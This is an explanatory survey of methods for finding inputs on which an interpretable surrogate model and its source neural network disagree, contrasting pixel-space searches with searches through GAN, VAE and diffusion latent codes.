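# Searching generative-model latent spaces for inputs where a surrogate and its source network disagree

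## Surrogate models, disagreement and generators

A surrogate model is a simpler model that stands in for a trained neural network. People build surrogates because networks are hard to interpret. A network's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can look up the rule by which it gave a particular answer. If a surrogate gives the same outputs, and a person can follow how it reaches them, it can serve as an explanation of the network. One natural way to test whether the outputs match is to search for inputs on which the two models disagree. The search can change raw inputs directly, pixel by pixel, or it can change the list of numbers that a generative model turns into an image, a text or a sound resembling its training data. Inputs found with a generative model tend to look like real data.

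The source network, f, is the network under study, and s is its surrogate. A disagreement input is an input on which f and s give different outputs. Software testers call it a triggering input, and vision scientists call it a controversial stimulus. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign an image a probability for each class on a fixed list. The top label is the class with the highest probability.

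### Trees, concepts and sparse replacements

The classic surrogate is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input that ends in a label. Craven and Shavlik's 1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows such a tree from a network's predictions. The network first labels the training examples, and the tree learns from those labels instead of the true ones. TREPAN adds one question at a time, always at the branch with the most fidelity to gain, measured as the share of inputs that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network still differ. Few examples remain deep in the tree, so TREPAN generates more by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's own distribution in the training data and having the network label the result.

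Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree's label agrees with the network's. Their trees, with at most 15 internal nodes, scored from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, wrote the same quantity as a formula, with T for the tree and X for the set of held-out test inputs:

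fidelity = (1/|X|) × Σ I[T(x) = f(x)], summed over every x in X,

where I is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they do not.

The fidelity formula contains no true labels, so a surrogate gains fidelity by copying the network's mistakes. A surrogate can also match a network closely while missing what made the network predict well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the costs. An ordinary linear regression on the costs accounted for 78%.

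A decision tree that splits on single pixels explains little, so some surrogates first convert the image into concepts. In *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an encoder reduces the image to a few numbers, the concepts, and only those relevant to the task are fed to a small decision tree. On images of three handwritten digits side by side, the surrogate needed two concepts and a tree with eight nodes to judge whether the second and third digits were the same. The surrogate also contains a small generator, a decoder that turns concept values back into images, which Pan and colleagues used to make extra training images for it.

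One prominent surrogate for a language model is a sparse replacement. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) started with the layers that process each token separately, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and replaced them with a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder. Only about a hundred of the substitute's components, or features, are active on any one token, and a person can often name what a feature responds to, such as acronyms. The largest substitute for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on a different set of prompts. Neither number measures the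 fidelity of sparse replacements in general. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) proposes that any such measure be tied to a stated dataset and a stated claim.

Which of two surrogates is better can also depend on the measure. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a less compute-intensive surrogate that keeps only the most active of the model's own neurons and adds one trained linear correction. The transcoders reconstructed the values inside the layer better, but the pruned surrogate came closer to the full model's output probabilities. The second measure is more relevant to a search for disagreement inputs, which compares outputs.

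### What an average leaves out

A fidelity of 99% on a test set of 10,000 inputs means that the two models disagree on 100 of them, but it does not measure agreement on inputs unlike those in the set. Churn is the expected share of inputs on which two models' labels differ. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, since two models that are both right must agree. Two classifiers that each err on 1% of test images can therefore differ on at most 2%, however differently they work, so high fidelity on an easy task may show little more than that both models are accurate.

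Average fidelity also depends on which inputs are included. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025), a study of attacks that copy a tree-based model by querying it, considers fidelity both on a test set and on 3,000 points spread uniformly over the input space. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the right closing bracket in strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. They then made surrogates by simplifying the attention mechanism, the part that draws information from earlier brackets. One surrogate kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine where the model attends.

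On new strings whose bracket pattern had occurred in training, this surrogate and the source network agreed nearly 100% of the time. On strings with unseen patterns, the source network still predicted almost perfectly, but the surrogate diverged considerably from it. Another surrogate, which forced all attention onto a single earlier bracket, stayed faithful on unseen patterns but diverged on deeper nesting by predicting slightly better than the source network. Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of gap in larger models trained on Java code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java, and to as low as 61% for programming languages absent from training. All these models are small by current standards.

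A surrogate's fidelity does not always fall on unfamiliar inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's R² against the network (1 is a perfect match) was about 0.65 both on that middle range and for the richest tenth. It dropped to 0.29 for the poorest tenth, a difference that an average over all three groups would have obscured.

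A surrogate can match its source network on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones for at least two reasons. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric reason for sparse surrogates. Such a surrogate rebuilds a layer's activity from a fixed set of directions that it learned on ordinary inputs. Unfamiliar inputs, such as text in another language, rotate the main directions of activity, and part of the activity then falls outside what the fixed set can express. If Δ is the distance between the surrogate's directions and the ones now in use, the avoidable loss is at least (γ/2)Δ², where γ is a positive number that depends on the new inputs, so any misalignment causes some avoidable loss.

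The other reason is that a surrogate can get the right answers by a different method. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) describes a source network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. When one list made up 5% of the training data, the surrogate acquired a component that responded to that list and output its stored answer, although the source network does not treat that list differently. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between predictions external fidelity, and warns that it does not guarantee a faithful decision process. Readers of explanations may not notice this mismatch. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.

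Proving that two models agree on every input can be computationally hard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that even deciding whether one decision tree matches a given collection of trees everywhere is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The survey also mentions a weaker requirement, that the models agree only on plausible inputs, such as those close to the data. For large neural networks, the practical approach is to search for inputs where the models disagree, and plausibility then becomes a consideration in choosing where to search.

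### Two search problems

Let D be a measure of the difference between two outputs. The direct form of the search, input-space search, is

maximise D(f(x), s(x)) over inputs x.

For an image, x is the whole grid of pixel values, and the search may change any of them. Latent search puts a generator G in between. G turns a latent code z, a list of numbers, into an image G(z), and the search changes only the code:

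maximise D(f(G(z)), s(G(z))) over latent codes z.

The two problems have the same objective but differ in the images they can reach. Latent search can reach only the generator's range, which is the set of images G can produce. Every G(z) is also a point x in input space, so the largest disagreement in the generator's range cannot exceed the largest disagreement in input space. In return, the images that latent search visits mostly resemble the generator's training data.

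If f, s and G are all smooth enough, either search can follow the gradient, the direction in which D rises fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is the gradient for the pixels multiplied by a matrix of how much each pixel changes with each number in the code. This multiplication removes pixel changes that no small change in the code can produce. An ordinary decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output jumps from one leaf to the next. With such a surrogate, a search has to work by trial and error, varying the codes that have scored best so far.

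Both formulas work for any two models, so s need not be interpretable. Most experiments so far have compared two ordinary classifiers rather than an interpretable surrogate with its source network.

Four choices of D are common, and they can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Two invented cases for a two-class classifier illustrate this. In case A, f gives the probabilities (0.51, 0.49) and s gives (0.49, 0.51). In case B, f gives (0.99, 0.01) and s gives (0.60, 0.40).

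| Measure D | How to compute it | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different top label | 1 if the top labels differ, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Distance between probability vectors | square root of the summed squared differences | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| KL divergence of s from f | sum over classes of f × ln(f/s) | 0.0008 | 0.46 |
| Difference in one class's probability | gap between f and s on the first class | 0.02 | 0.39 |

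By top label, only case A is a disagreement, though the models there are almost identical. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) describes the opposite problem: two models that give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.2 still count as agreeing if both rank that class first. The label is also a poor guide for a search because D stays at 0 until it flips to 1. A search can instead try to increase one of the graded measures and use the label only to decide when to stop.

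KL divergence is not symmetric (swapping f and s in case B raises it from 0.46 to 1.18) and has no upper limit, so a class to which s gives almost no probability can dominate the total. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each model from the midpoint between them, is symmetric and bounded. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes it as a common choice. The single-class difference suits a narrower question, such as whether the surrogate gives too little probability to a particular class.

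### From a latent code to an image

This research uses three kinds of generator. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses all three to generate test images for classifiers. The running times and most of the code sizes below come from that paper.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and returns a mean and a spread for each number in the image's code. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from a code drawn using that mean and spread. Training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt images, and it also penalizes codes that depart from a standard bell curve, again using a KL divergence. The second penalty packs the codes together, so a point between the codes of two real images also tends to decode to something image-like.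 To make a new image, one draws a code from the bell curve and runs the decoder once. One can also encode a real image and move its code a little, which gives the search a known starting point.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a random code into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training alternates between the two, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Afterwards only the generator is needed, and it produces an image from a code in a single pass. Conditional GANs also take a class label, which specifies what kind of image to generate. GAN images are often more realistic than a VAE's, but training can settle on a few kinds of image and neglect the rest. A GAN also has no encoder, so it provides no code for a real image.

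A diffusion model is trained by mixing random noise into real images over a series of steps, until almost nothing else is left, and teaching a network to undo the mixing. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise, which is the latent code z, and applies the network repeatedly. Stable Diffusion, the model that Maryam and colleagues used, does this on a compressed array, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. A text encoder turns a written prompt into numbers that steer each step, and a setting called the guidance scale fixes how closely the image follows the prompt. If the procedure adds no fresh noise on the way, the same code and prompt always yield the same image, so one can search G(z) like any other function. Generation is slow because the network runs repeatedly. An image took one to two seconds, compared with 0.3 to 21 milliseconds for the VAEs and GANs.

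The codes are usually much shorter than the images. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and the GAN for it works from a code of 100 numbers. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, three for each pixel, and Stable Diffusion's code has 16,384, a forty-eighth as many. But Maryam and colleagues also had Stable Diffusion draw MNIST digits, and there the code was some twenty times longer than the list of pixels. The more dependable advantage of codes is that they tend to produce recognisable images. Almost every random setting of 784 pixels is grey static, whereas 99 of 100 random codes for the digit GAN gave an image that the classifier under test labelled as intended.

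### Where to search

Researchers disagree about where to search. Some prefer to search input space directly, because a surrogate that matches its source network only on natural-looking images matches it only partially, and a generator may be unable to produce the inputs that would reveal the difference. Searching input space also avoids relying on a third model with faults of its own.

Advocates of latent search reply that editing pixels tends to produce disagreements on images that would never occur in practice. They want what the software-testing literature calls valid inputs, which people recognise as belonging to the task's domain. Validity differs from label preservation, which means that a changed image still belongs to its original class. A 9 that has drifted into a 4 is valid but has lost its label. Testers looking for a classifier's mistakes cannot use such an image, because the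 expected answer is no longer correct. Comparing the source network f with its surrogate s requires no correct answer, so the image still counts if the two models disagree on it. Validity remains a concern, as do artifacts, which are image features that come from the generator rather than the data.

The third approach is to run both models over a large collection of real images and keep those on which they differ. This avoids arguments about whether the images are realistic, but the method can find only images that someone has already collected.

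## The case for searching the input itself

A search over a generator's latent space can find only images that the generator can produce. If a generator trained on handwritten digits never learned to draw smudged, badly lit or half-covered images, and a surrogate disagrees with its source network on such images, no latent code leads to the disagreement. A search over the pixels can reach every image that the two models accept. In *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation*, Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) state the principle behind this view, that a copy is functionally identical to the original only if the two give the same output for every input.

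Familiar images are a poor place to look for disagreement because accurate classifiers mostly agree on them. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) describes a hypothetical network that separates pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, because owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, this network would behave much like one that recognises the animals, but a phone snapshot of a lion might distinguish the two. An unrestricted search can still move toward natural images if the two models differ most on those.

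### Editing real images

*DeepXplore* (2017) describes a tool of the same name that compares several networks trained for the same task. The tool starts from a real input, the seed, to which all the networks give the same label c. It picks one network at random, F_j, and tries to lower that network's probability for c while keeping the other networks' probabilities high. The joint objective is

maximise Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ × F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ × n(x), summed over every network k except j.

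Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has yet activated, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The last term favours inputs that activate more neurons, on the theory that idle neurons hold untested behaviour. With one source network f, one surrogate s as the chosen network, λ₁ = 1 and no neuron term, the objective is the gap between the probabilities that f and s give to class c.

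Each round computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels, adjusts it to satisfy a constraint on how the image may change, and updates the image by one step. This repeats until the chosen network's label differs from the others'. One constraint allows only brightening or darkening, by the same amount at every pixel. Another confines the change to a small rectangle, to imitate an object covering part of the lens, and a third adds small dark patches that imitate dirt.

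The lighting rule alone was enough to make three well-known ImageNet classifiers disagree. From 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found at least 1,969 disagreement inputs for each. For three small digit classifiers, it found between 827 and 1,968. The rule allows only lighting changes but limits their size only by keeping pixel values in the normal range, so the resulting picture can still be implausibly dark.

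Input-space search also works where a good generator may not exist. DeepXplore compared three detectors of malicious Android apps by adding, but never deleting, entries in an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions. All 2,000 seeds in each run led to a disagreement, and the search didn't require training a model to produce realistic apps.

These counts don't measure how many distinct faults were found, because tiny changes to one disagreement input can yield many more with the same cause, as *DeepXplore* warns. In one run on digits, a stronger neuron term reduced the number of disagreement inputs found from 871 to 776 but produced images further from their seeds, which the paper treats as greater diversity. Distance from the seed is an imperfect measure of diversity, because many images can lie far from their seeds and still show the same fault.

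DLFuzz (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), a successor to DeepXplore, needs only one network. It changes an image very slightly and checks whether the network's label changes. Its objective raises the probabilities of the classes just behind the top one, lowers that of the top class, and again includes a term for activating neurons. DLFuzz generated more than four times as many adversarial inputs as DeepXplore, with changes about a tenth of the size on average. Guo and colleagues looked through all 366 and found none whose content had changed. But a label change in one network does not guarantee that a surrogate and its source disagree, so a tester would still have to run both models on every image to check.

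Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built DFLARE, described in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, to compare a network with a compressed copy that runs on a phone or another small device. Engineers make these copies by storing the weights with fewer bits, deleting weights that matter little, or training a smaller network to imitate the original. Like a surrogate, a compressed copy is meant to reproduce the original's outputs, but it is no easier to interpret than the original. On three pairs of models, the ordinary test sets of 10,000 images contained only 9, 5 and 62 disagreements.

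DFLARE uses no gradients, which compressed models often do not provide. It applies a random edit to the seed, such as noise, blur or altered pixels, and checks whether the two top labels now differ. If they do not, it scores the edited image x by

H(x) = D(x)/δ + O(x).

D is the gap between the two models' highest probabilities, and δ is 0.001. O is 1 if the pair of output vectors is unlike any seen earlier in the search and 0 otherwise. An image that scores at least as high as the best so far becomes the starting point for the next edit. DFLARE also tracks which kinds of edit have raised the score and chooses those more often.

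Tian and colleagues tested this search on 21 pairs of models, with 500 seeds for each, and found a disagreement from every seed. The search needed about 25 queries to the pair on average, against about 3,600 for DiffChaser, an earlier tool. Most of the gain came from the novelty term O. Without it, the average success rate fell to 83%, and for one digit classifier with 8-bit weights it fell to 39%. Choosing the edits at random lengthened the search by only about 5%. The method needs only the models' outputs, so a tester could apply it to a decision tree, but a tree gives few distinct outputs, so the score would often not change. For speech recognition, Tian and colleagues replaced the image edits with changes of pitch, speed, timing and volume, and again found a disagreement from every clip.

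DRFuzz (ICSE 2023) looks for regression faults, which are failures that a new version of a system introduces. It selects editing rules by their past success and favours diverse faults. A GAN checks that the edited images are realistic. Its developers call this realism "fidelity", which is different from the fidelity of a surrogate. The search does not move through latent codes.

### Starting from noise

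Golan and colleagues do without a seed. They wanted to know which of several image classifiers sees most like a person, and natural images could not decide it because the classifiers mostly agreed on them. So they synthesised controversial stimuli, images that one model confidently assigns to one class and another model confidently assigns to a different class. For two models f and s and two classes a and b, the score of an image x is

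score(x) = min { f_a(x), 1 − f_b(x), s_b(x), 1 − s_a(x) },

where f_a(x) is the probability that f gives to class a. The score is high only if f detects a and not b while s detects b and not a. Suppose f gives a 7 a probability of 0.9 and a 3 a probability of 0.1, while s gives the 3 a probability of 0.8 and the 7 a probability of 0.3. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.7. Two nearly identical models that split 0.51 to 0.49 in opposite directions score only 0.51. Golan and colleagues treated a score of 0.75 as sufficiently controversial, which excludes such near-ties.

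The image starts as random grey values. The search follows the gradient of a smoothed version of the score with respect to the pixels until the smoothed score stops improving. The search can fail, and no controversial image exists if the two models assign exactly the same images to the two classes.

The first experiment compared nine models of handwritten digits. Some were ordinary classifiers, others were adversarially trained (on images altered to fool them), and a few were generative, meaning they model what each digit looks like. One of the generative models had a separate VAE for each digit. Each model gave every digit a separate probability, so an image could count as several digits or as none. With 36 pairs of models and 90 ordered pairs of digits, the search had 3,240 targets. Golan and colleagues chose 720 of the resulting images, 20 for each pair of models, and mixed them with 100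 real test images. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each digit, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%.

The second experiment used seven models of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each of two rounds, 30 people rated 420 controversial images and 60 real ones, and the second round used new controversial images. The model built from VAEs predicted people's ratings best for digits, and a hybrid of classifier and generative model did best for photographs. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did. On the real images alone, ordinary classifiers did better than the overall winners.

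These models were all rival classifiers, not surrogates of one another. The method carries over directly to surrogates because the score needs only two sets of class probabilities. However, Golan and colleagues did not test it on an interpretable surrogate, and a decision tree would not supply the gradient.

### Training a generator to widen the gap

Another method uses a generator but drops the demand that its output look real. In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Engineers often lack the teacher's training data, so Fang and colleagues trained a generator to invent the student's lessons. With the teacher as f and the student as s, the two goals are

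min over s, max over G: the average over random codes z of (1/n) × Σ |f(G(z)) − s(G(z))|,

where the sum runs over the n numbers in each output. Training alternates. In one stage the generator stays fixed, and the student takes five steps toward the teacher's outputs on generated images. In the next stage both models stay fixed, and the generator takes one step toward images on which they differ more. Fang and colleagues chose the absolute difference because the gradients of the squared error and of the KL divergence fade as the student catches up, and the generator then stops learning.

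This method keeps the codes random and trains the generator's weights, so the generator's range moves toward the disagreements. Latent search instead keeps the weights fixed and looks for a code that produces a disagreement. The method uses no real images, and nothing ties the range to real data. At any point in training, though, the generator can produce only what its current weights allow.

Fang and colleagues describe the generated images as unrecognisable to people, yet students that learned from them could classify real images:

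| What the student learned from | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 98.8% | 93.9% | 73.3% |
| Generator trained to widen the gap | 98.3% | 93.3% | 67.7% |
| Random noise images | 74.7% | 10.1% | 1.5% |
| *The teacher's own accuracy* | *98.9%* | *95.5%* | *77.5%* |

This is good evidence for searching beyond natural images. A student that learned to match its teacher on nonsense images also learned most of what the teacher does with real ones, so behaviour on the two kinds of image is connected. The student learned almost nothing from random noise on the harder tasks, so the choice of unnatural images matters a great deal. The figures measure accuracy on real test images, not how often student and teacher agree elsewhere.

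*Enhancing Data-Free Adversarial Distillation with Activation Regularization and Virtual Interpolation* (Qu, Wang and Xiao, 2021) offers an explanation based on a toy problem with two crescent-shaped groups of points. The generated points spread over the input space and moved toward the empty region between the groups, where the teacher's boundary runs. Qu and colleagues also found the process inefficient, so they added a term that favours images to which the teacher responds strongly and confidently, and trained on blends of two generated images. With these changes, the student reached 77.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with the teacher's 81.13%. The gain came partly from restricting the search, so an unrestricted search is not the most efficient one even for distillation.

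A moving generator causes another difficulty. Patel, Mopuri and Qiu (2023), in *Learning to Retain while Acquiring*, report that students forget earlier samples as the generator shifts, and that their accuracy then swings up and down during training. One remedy is to store old images and replay them, or to train a VAE that can regenerate them. Patel and colleagues went further and made each update on new images take account of the old ones:

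minimise L_new(θ) + L_old(θ − α∇L_new(θ)).

L_new and L_old are the student's losses on new and stored images, θ is the student's weights, and α is a step size. The second term measures how well the student would do on the old images after a trial step on the new ones. A first-order expansion shows that this term favours steps that reduce both losses.

On CIFAR-10, a student's accuracy averaged 83.6% over all of training without replay and 88.1% with Patel and colleagues' method using VAE replay. Peak accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.0%, so forgetting mainly made training unstable. On photographs of house numbers, simple replay even cut average accuracy over the last fifth of training from 95.7% to 81.7%. These are again accuracies on real images, which only indirectly measure what the student forgot.

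Because of this forgetting, a surrogate repaired with the disagreements a search finds may pass on the newest cases and fail again on the old ones. A tester should therefore keep every case and rerun it.

If the aim is only to test a finished surrogate, s stays fixed and just the maximising half of the procedure remains. Fang and colleagues argue that their generator keeps its images varied because the student soon learns any kind it repeats, which forces the generator to find another. A fixed surrogate doesn't learn, so the generator could keep producing one kind of disagreement indefinitely.

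### Why disagreement is a good target

A tester looking for a classifier's mistakes needs the right answers, and some of those are hard to find. *DeepXplore* gives the example of a possibly malicious program, which even a security professional may be unable to judge without running it. Adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly to change a classifier's answer, usually avoid the problem by assuming that a small enough alteration leaves the true class unchanged. Golan and colleagues note that this assumption can fail, because a person can turn one digit into another by hand without exceeding the permitted size of alteration.

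Comparing two models removes the need for the assumption. If they give the same image different labels, at least one is wrong, whatever the image shows, so the search needs no human judgement. Golan and colleagues needed human ratings only afterwards, to decide which model was closer to people. Testing a surrogate doesn't require even that step, because fidelity doesn't depend on true labels. Any disagreement lowers the surrogate's fidelity, even when the source network is wrong or the image shows only static, which has no correct label.

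Attacking the source network alone may reveal few disagreements with the surrogate because, as Golan and colleagues point out, an image that fools one model may fool the other in the same way. Tian and colleagues tested this approach on digits, using two standard attacks, FGSM and CW, against three compressed models. On average, only 18.6 of 10,000 adversarial images made the compressed model and the original disagree. Two compressed digit classifiers in the same work disagreed with their originals on 9 and 5 of the 10,000 ordinary test images, so the attacks may have found only two to four times as many disagreements as the ordinary images did.

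That figure supports searching for disagreement directly, but only weakly. Tian and colleagues report it in a few lines as a preliminary check and do not give the strength of the attacks or the number of images that fooled either model. A compressed copy also keeps most of the original's structure, so an attack on one is likely to work on the other. A surrogate with a different structure, such as a small decision tree, may resist an attack that fools its source network, and every such image would then be a disagreement input. Tian and colleagues also cite studies in which compression protected a model against attacks, and in those cases the two models would have disagreed more often on the attacked images.

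### When the results look like noise

The main objection is that the search tends to return images that look like noise. Controversial stimuli for two ordinary digit classifiers were meaningless to people, although the models confidently classified them as different digits. This happened even though one classifier's training had included pictures without digits. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that DFLARE's images may not follow the distribution of real data, but answer that blur, noise and altered pixels imitate what cameras produce. This justifies the kinds of edit better than it justifies long chains of them. A user who wants to know whether a surrogate explains how a network handles real photographs may reasonably ask why noise should matter.

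One argument for searching the input itself is that a faithful surrogate should match its source network even on unrecognisable inputs. If the source network confidently classifies a patch of static as a 7, a surrogate that classifies it as a 3 has failed to reproduce part of the network's behaviour. The mismatch can also show that the surrogate reaches its usual answers by a different method, as with the imaginary network that recognises cameras. Data-free distillation gives the argument some empirical support, since training a student to match its teacher on unrecognisable images brought it close to the teacher's accuracy on real ones.

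Searching pixels does not always produce noise. When Golan and colleagues paired an ordinary digit classifier with one of the generative models, the same search from the same random start almost always produced a recognisable digit, the one the generative model detected. Pairing the classifier with an adversarially trained model produced traces of digits. The noise therefore depends largely on which models are compared. If both accept static as a digit, the search can reach a disagreement most directly by producing static. Comparing an ordinary classifier with an interpretable surrogate would probably produce noise too, because nothing in the surrogate's training teaches it to reject such images.

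The reply is weaker as a guide to how serious a disagreement is. A surrogate simpler than its source network must differ from it somewhere, and an unlimited search will usually find where. DFLARE succeeded on every seed for all 21 pairs, including those where the surrogate was as accurate as its source. Tian and colleagues trained a small add-on that corrected about a third of the disagreements in held-out tests, but DFLARE still succeeded from every seed on the six repaired models they tried, so its success rate cannot rank these surrogates.

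Surrogates can be ranked by how much effort a search needs to find a disagreement, with more effort indicating a better surrogate. Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of a network's weights, and the more weights they altered, the sooner DFLARE found a disagreement, with correlations between −0.97 and −0.99 for the three networks. They also made thirteen copies of one photograph classifier, each with a different layer pruned. The copies' accuracy ranged only from 86.24% to 86.37%, but DFLARE needed far more queries for copies with a late layer pruned than for those with an early one. This ranking does not require deciding whether the final image looks real, but it depends on the starting images and the permitted edits, so two surrogates are comparable only under the same search.

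## The case for searching GAN and VAE latent spaces

Advocates of latent search argue that few pixel arrays are meaningful images. An unrestricted search tends to end in static, because almost any score is easy to satisfy in so large a space. In *SINVAD*, Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) mention a well-known example, a noise-like image that a classifier confidently labels a cheetah. They find such images interesting, but of little use for learning when a network will fail after release. They also object to small pixel edits of the kind DeepXplore makes. A tester who finds a failure that way can't tell how to repair the network, or whether the failure matters, since the edited image is unlikely to occur in practice.

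Someone who relies on a surrogate to explain how a network classifies medical scans may likewise care only about scans. On this view, the search should stay among plausible images, and a generator's range is a practical approximation of them. Kang and colleagues concede that the approximation is imperfect because their generator learned from a limited sample of plausible images, so they treat its value as a question for experiment.

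### Moving a code until the label changes

The idea grew out of work on adversarial examples. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, wanted altered inputs that people could learn something from, such as a handwritten 5 with a fainter vertical stroke that a classifier reads as a 3. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images. A GAN has no encoder, so they also trained a network called an inverter, I, to supply the code for a real image. Its training rewards it when the generator can rebuild a real image from the code, and when it recovers the code behind a generated image. The attack on a classifier f is then

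minimise ‖z − I(x)‖ over codes z, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The search looks for the code closest to the original image's code, I(x), that produces an image with a different label. It draws 5,000 random codes near I(x), widens the range in steps of 0.01 until at least one image gets a different label, and keeps the closest code that does so. A variant that starts with a wide range and narrows it ran about four times as fast.

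This method needs only the classifier's predictions, so it also works on models without gradients. Zhao and colleagues tried it on a random forest of five decision trees that vote (90.45% accurate on digits) and on LeNet, a small neural network (98.71%). Over 100 test digits, the search had to move the latent code by 1.24 on average to change the forest's label and by 1.61 to change LeNet's. LeNet needed the larger move for 78% of the digits. Across 80 other digit classifiers, the more accurate ones also generally needed larger moves.

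Zhao and colleagues used these distances to rank classifiers without labelled data, but the distances can also imply disagreements. Suppose the forest and LeNet give the original digit the same label, and the forest's label first changes at distance 1.2 and LeNet's at 1.6. LeNet's label has not yet changed at the point where the forest's does, so the two models disagree on that image. This inference holds only if the search found LeNet's nearest change, and random sampling guarantees only an upper bound on that distance. The comparison is close to testing a tree-based surrogate against a network, but the forest learned from the true labels rather than LeNet's outputs.

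The method extends to text, where small edits to the raw input often produce ungrammatical sentences. Zhao and colleagues used a sentence generator to attack three classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and again the most accurate classifier took the largest changes to fool. They also searched for English sentences that made Google Translate, as of October 2017, drop a verb. Its German translation of "People sitting in a living room eating" left out "eating".

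The approach has the same faults as the GAN it uses. Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to keep training from collapsing. Some larger moves in latent space also changed the digit's class, though such images can still be used to compare two models.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used the same idea to explain classifiers, and followed the gradient instead of sampling. They encode a real image x and then change its code to

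minimise L(x, G(z)) + λ × ℓ(f(G(z)), y).

L measures how far the new image has moved from x, ℓ is small when the classifier gives the image the chosen target label y, and λ balances the two. The search stops when the label switches. A toy example shows how the generator keeps the search on the data. The data lie on a curve in a plane, and a straight line separates the two classes. An ordinary adversarial attack moves straight toward the line and leaves the curve, while the latent search follows the curve until it crosses the line.

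In the main experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained two networks to tell black hair from blond in photographs of celebrities, one on all the suitable photographs and the other on a biased set in which every black-haired person was a man and every blond person a woman. The search then changed each face until the hair label switched, and a separate classifier judged whether the person's apparent gender had also changed. Apparent gender changed in 17% of faces with the first network and 43% with the biased one. Among blond women, the share rose from about 5% to 50%. The biased network's lower accuracy (91.6%, against 99.3%) was a sign of a problem, but it took the generated faces to show that the network was linking hair color to gender.

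Joshi and colleagues name their reliance on the generator as a limitation. Their search changed the apparent gender of 17% of people even for the network with unbiased training, and some of that may come from the generator, if its faces tie hair colour to gender. Both classifiers shared one generator, so the difference between their figures is better evidence about the classifiers than either figure alone. The search ran separately for each classifier and did not look for faces on which the two disagreed.

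### Pixels and codes compared

SINVAD, a method by Kang and colleagues, encodes a real image with a VAE, changes the code and decodes the result. For MNIST digits, the code has 400 numbers.

To check that this keeps images plausible, they ran the same search over pixels and over VAE codes. Each image was scored by how unusual a digit classifier's internal activity was compared with training, and the search aimed for a set score. It started from a random point, changed one number at a time, and kept each change that brought the score closer to the target. Both searches reached similar scores, but the pixel search produced an image without any overall structure, while the VAE search produced something like a digit. In a plot of the classifier's internal activity, the VAE images were nearer to the real digits and the pixel images were around the edges.

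Kang and colleagues judged plausibility by eye, from examples, and their baseline, a search that changes one pixel at a time, was weak. Golan and colleagues followed gradients over pixels and often reached recognisable digits when one of the two models required them. Kang and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that a VAE can help a crude search find plausible inputs, but not that every pixel search needs one.

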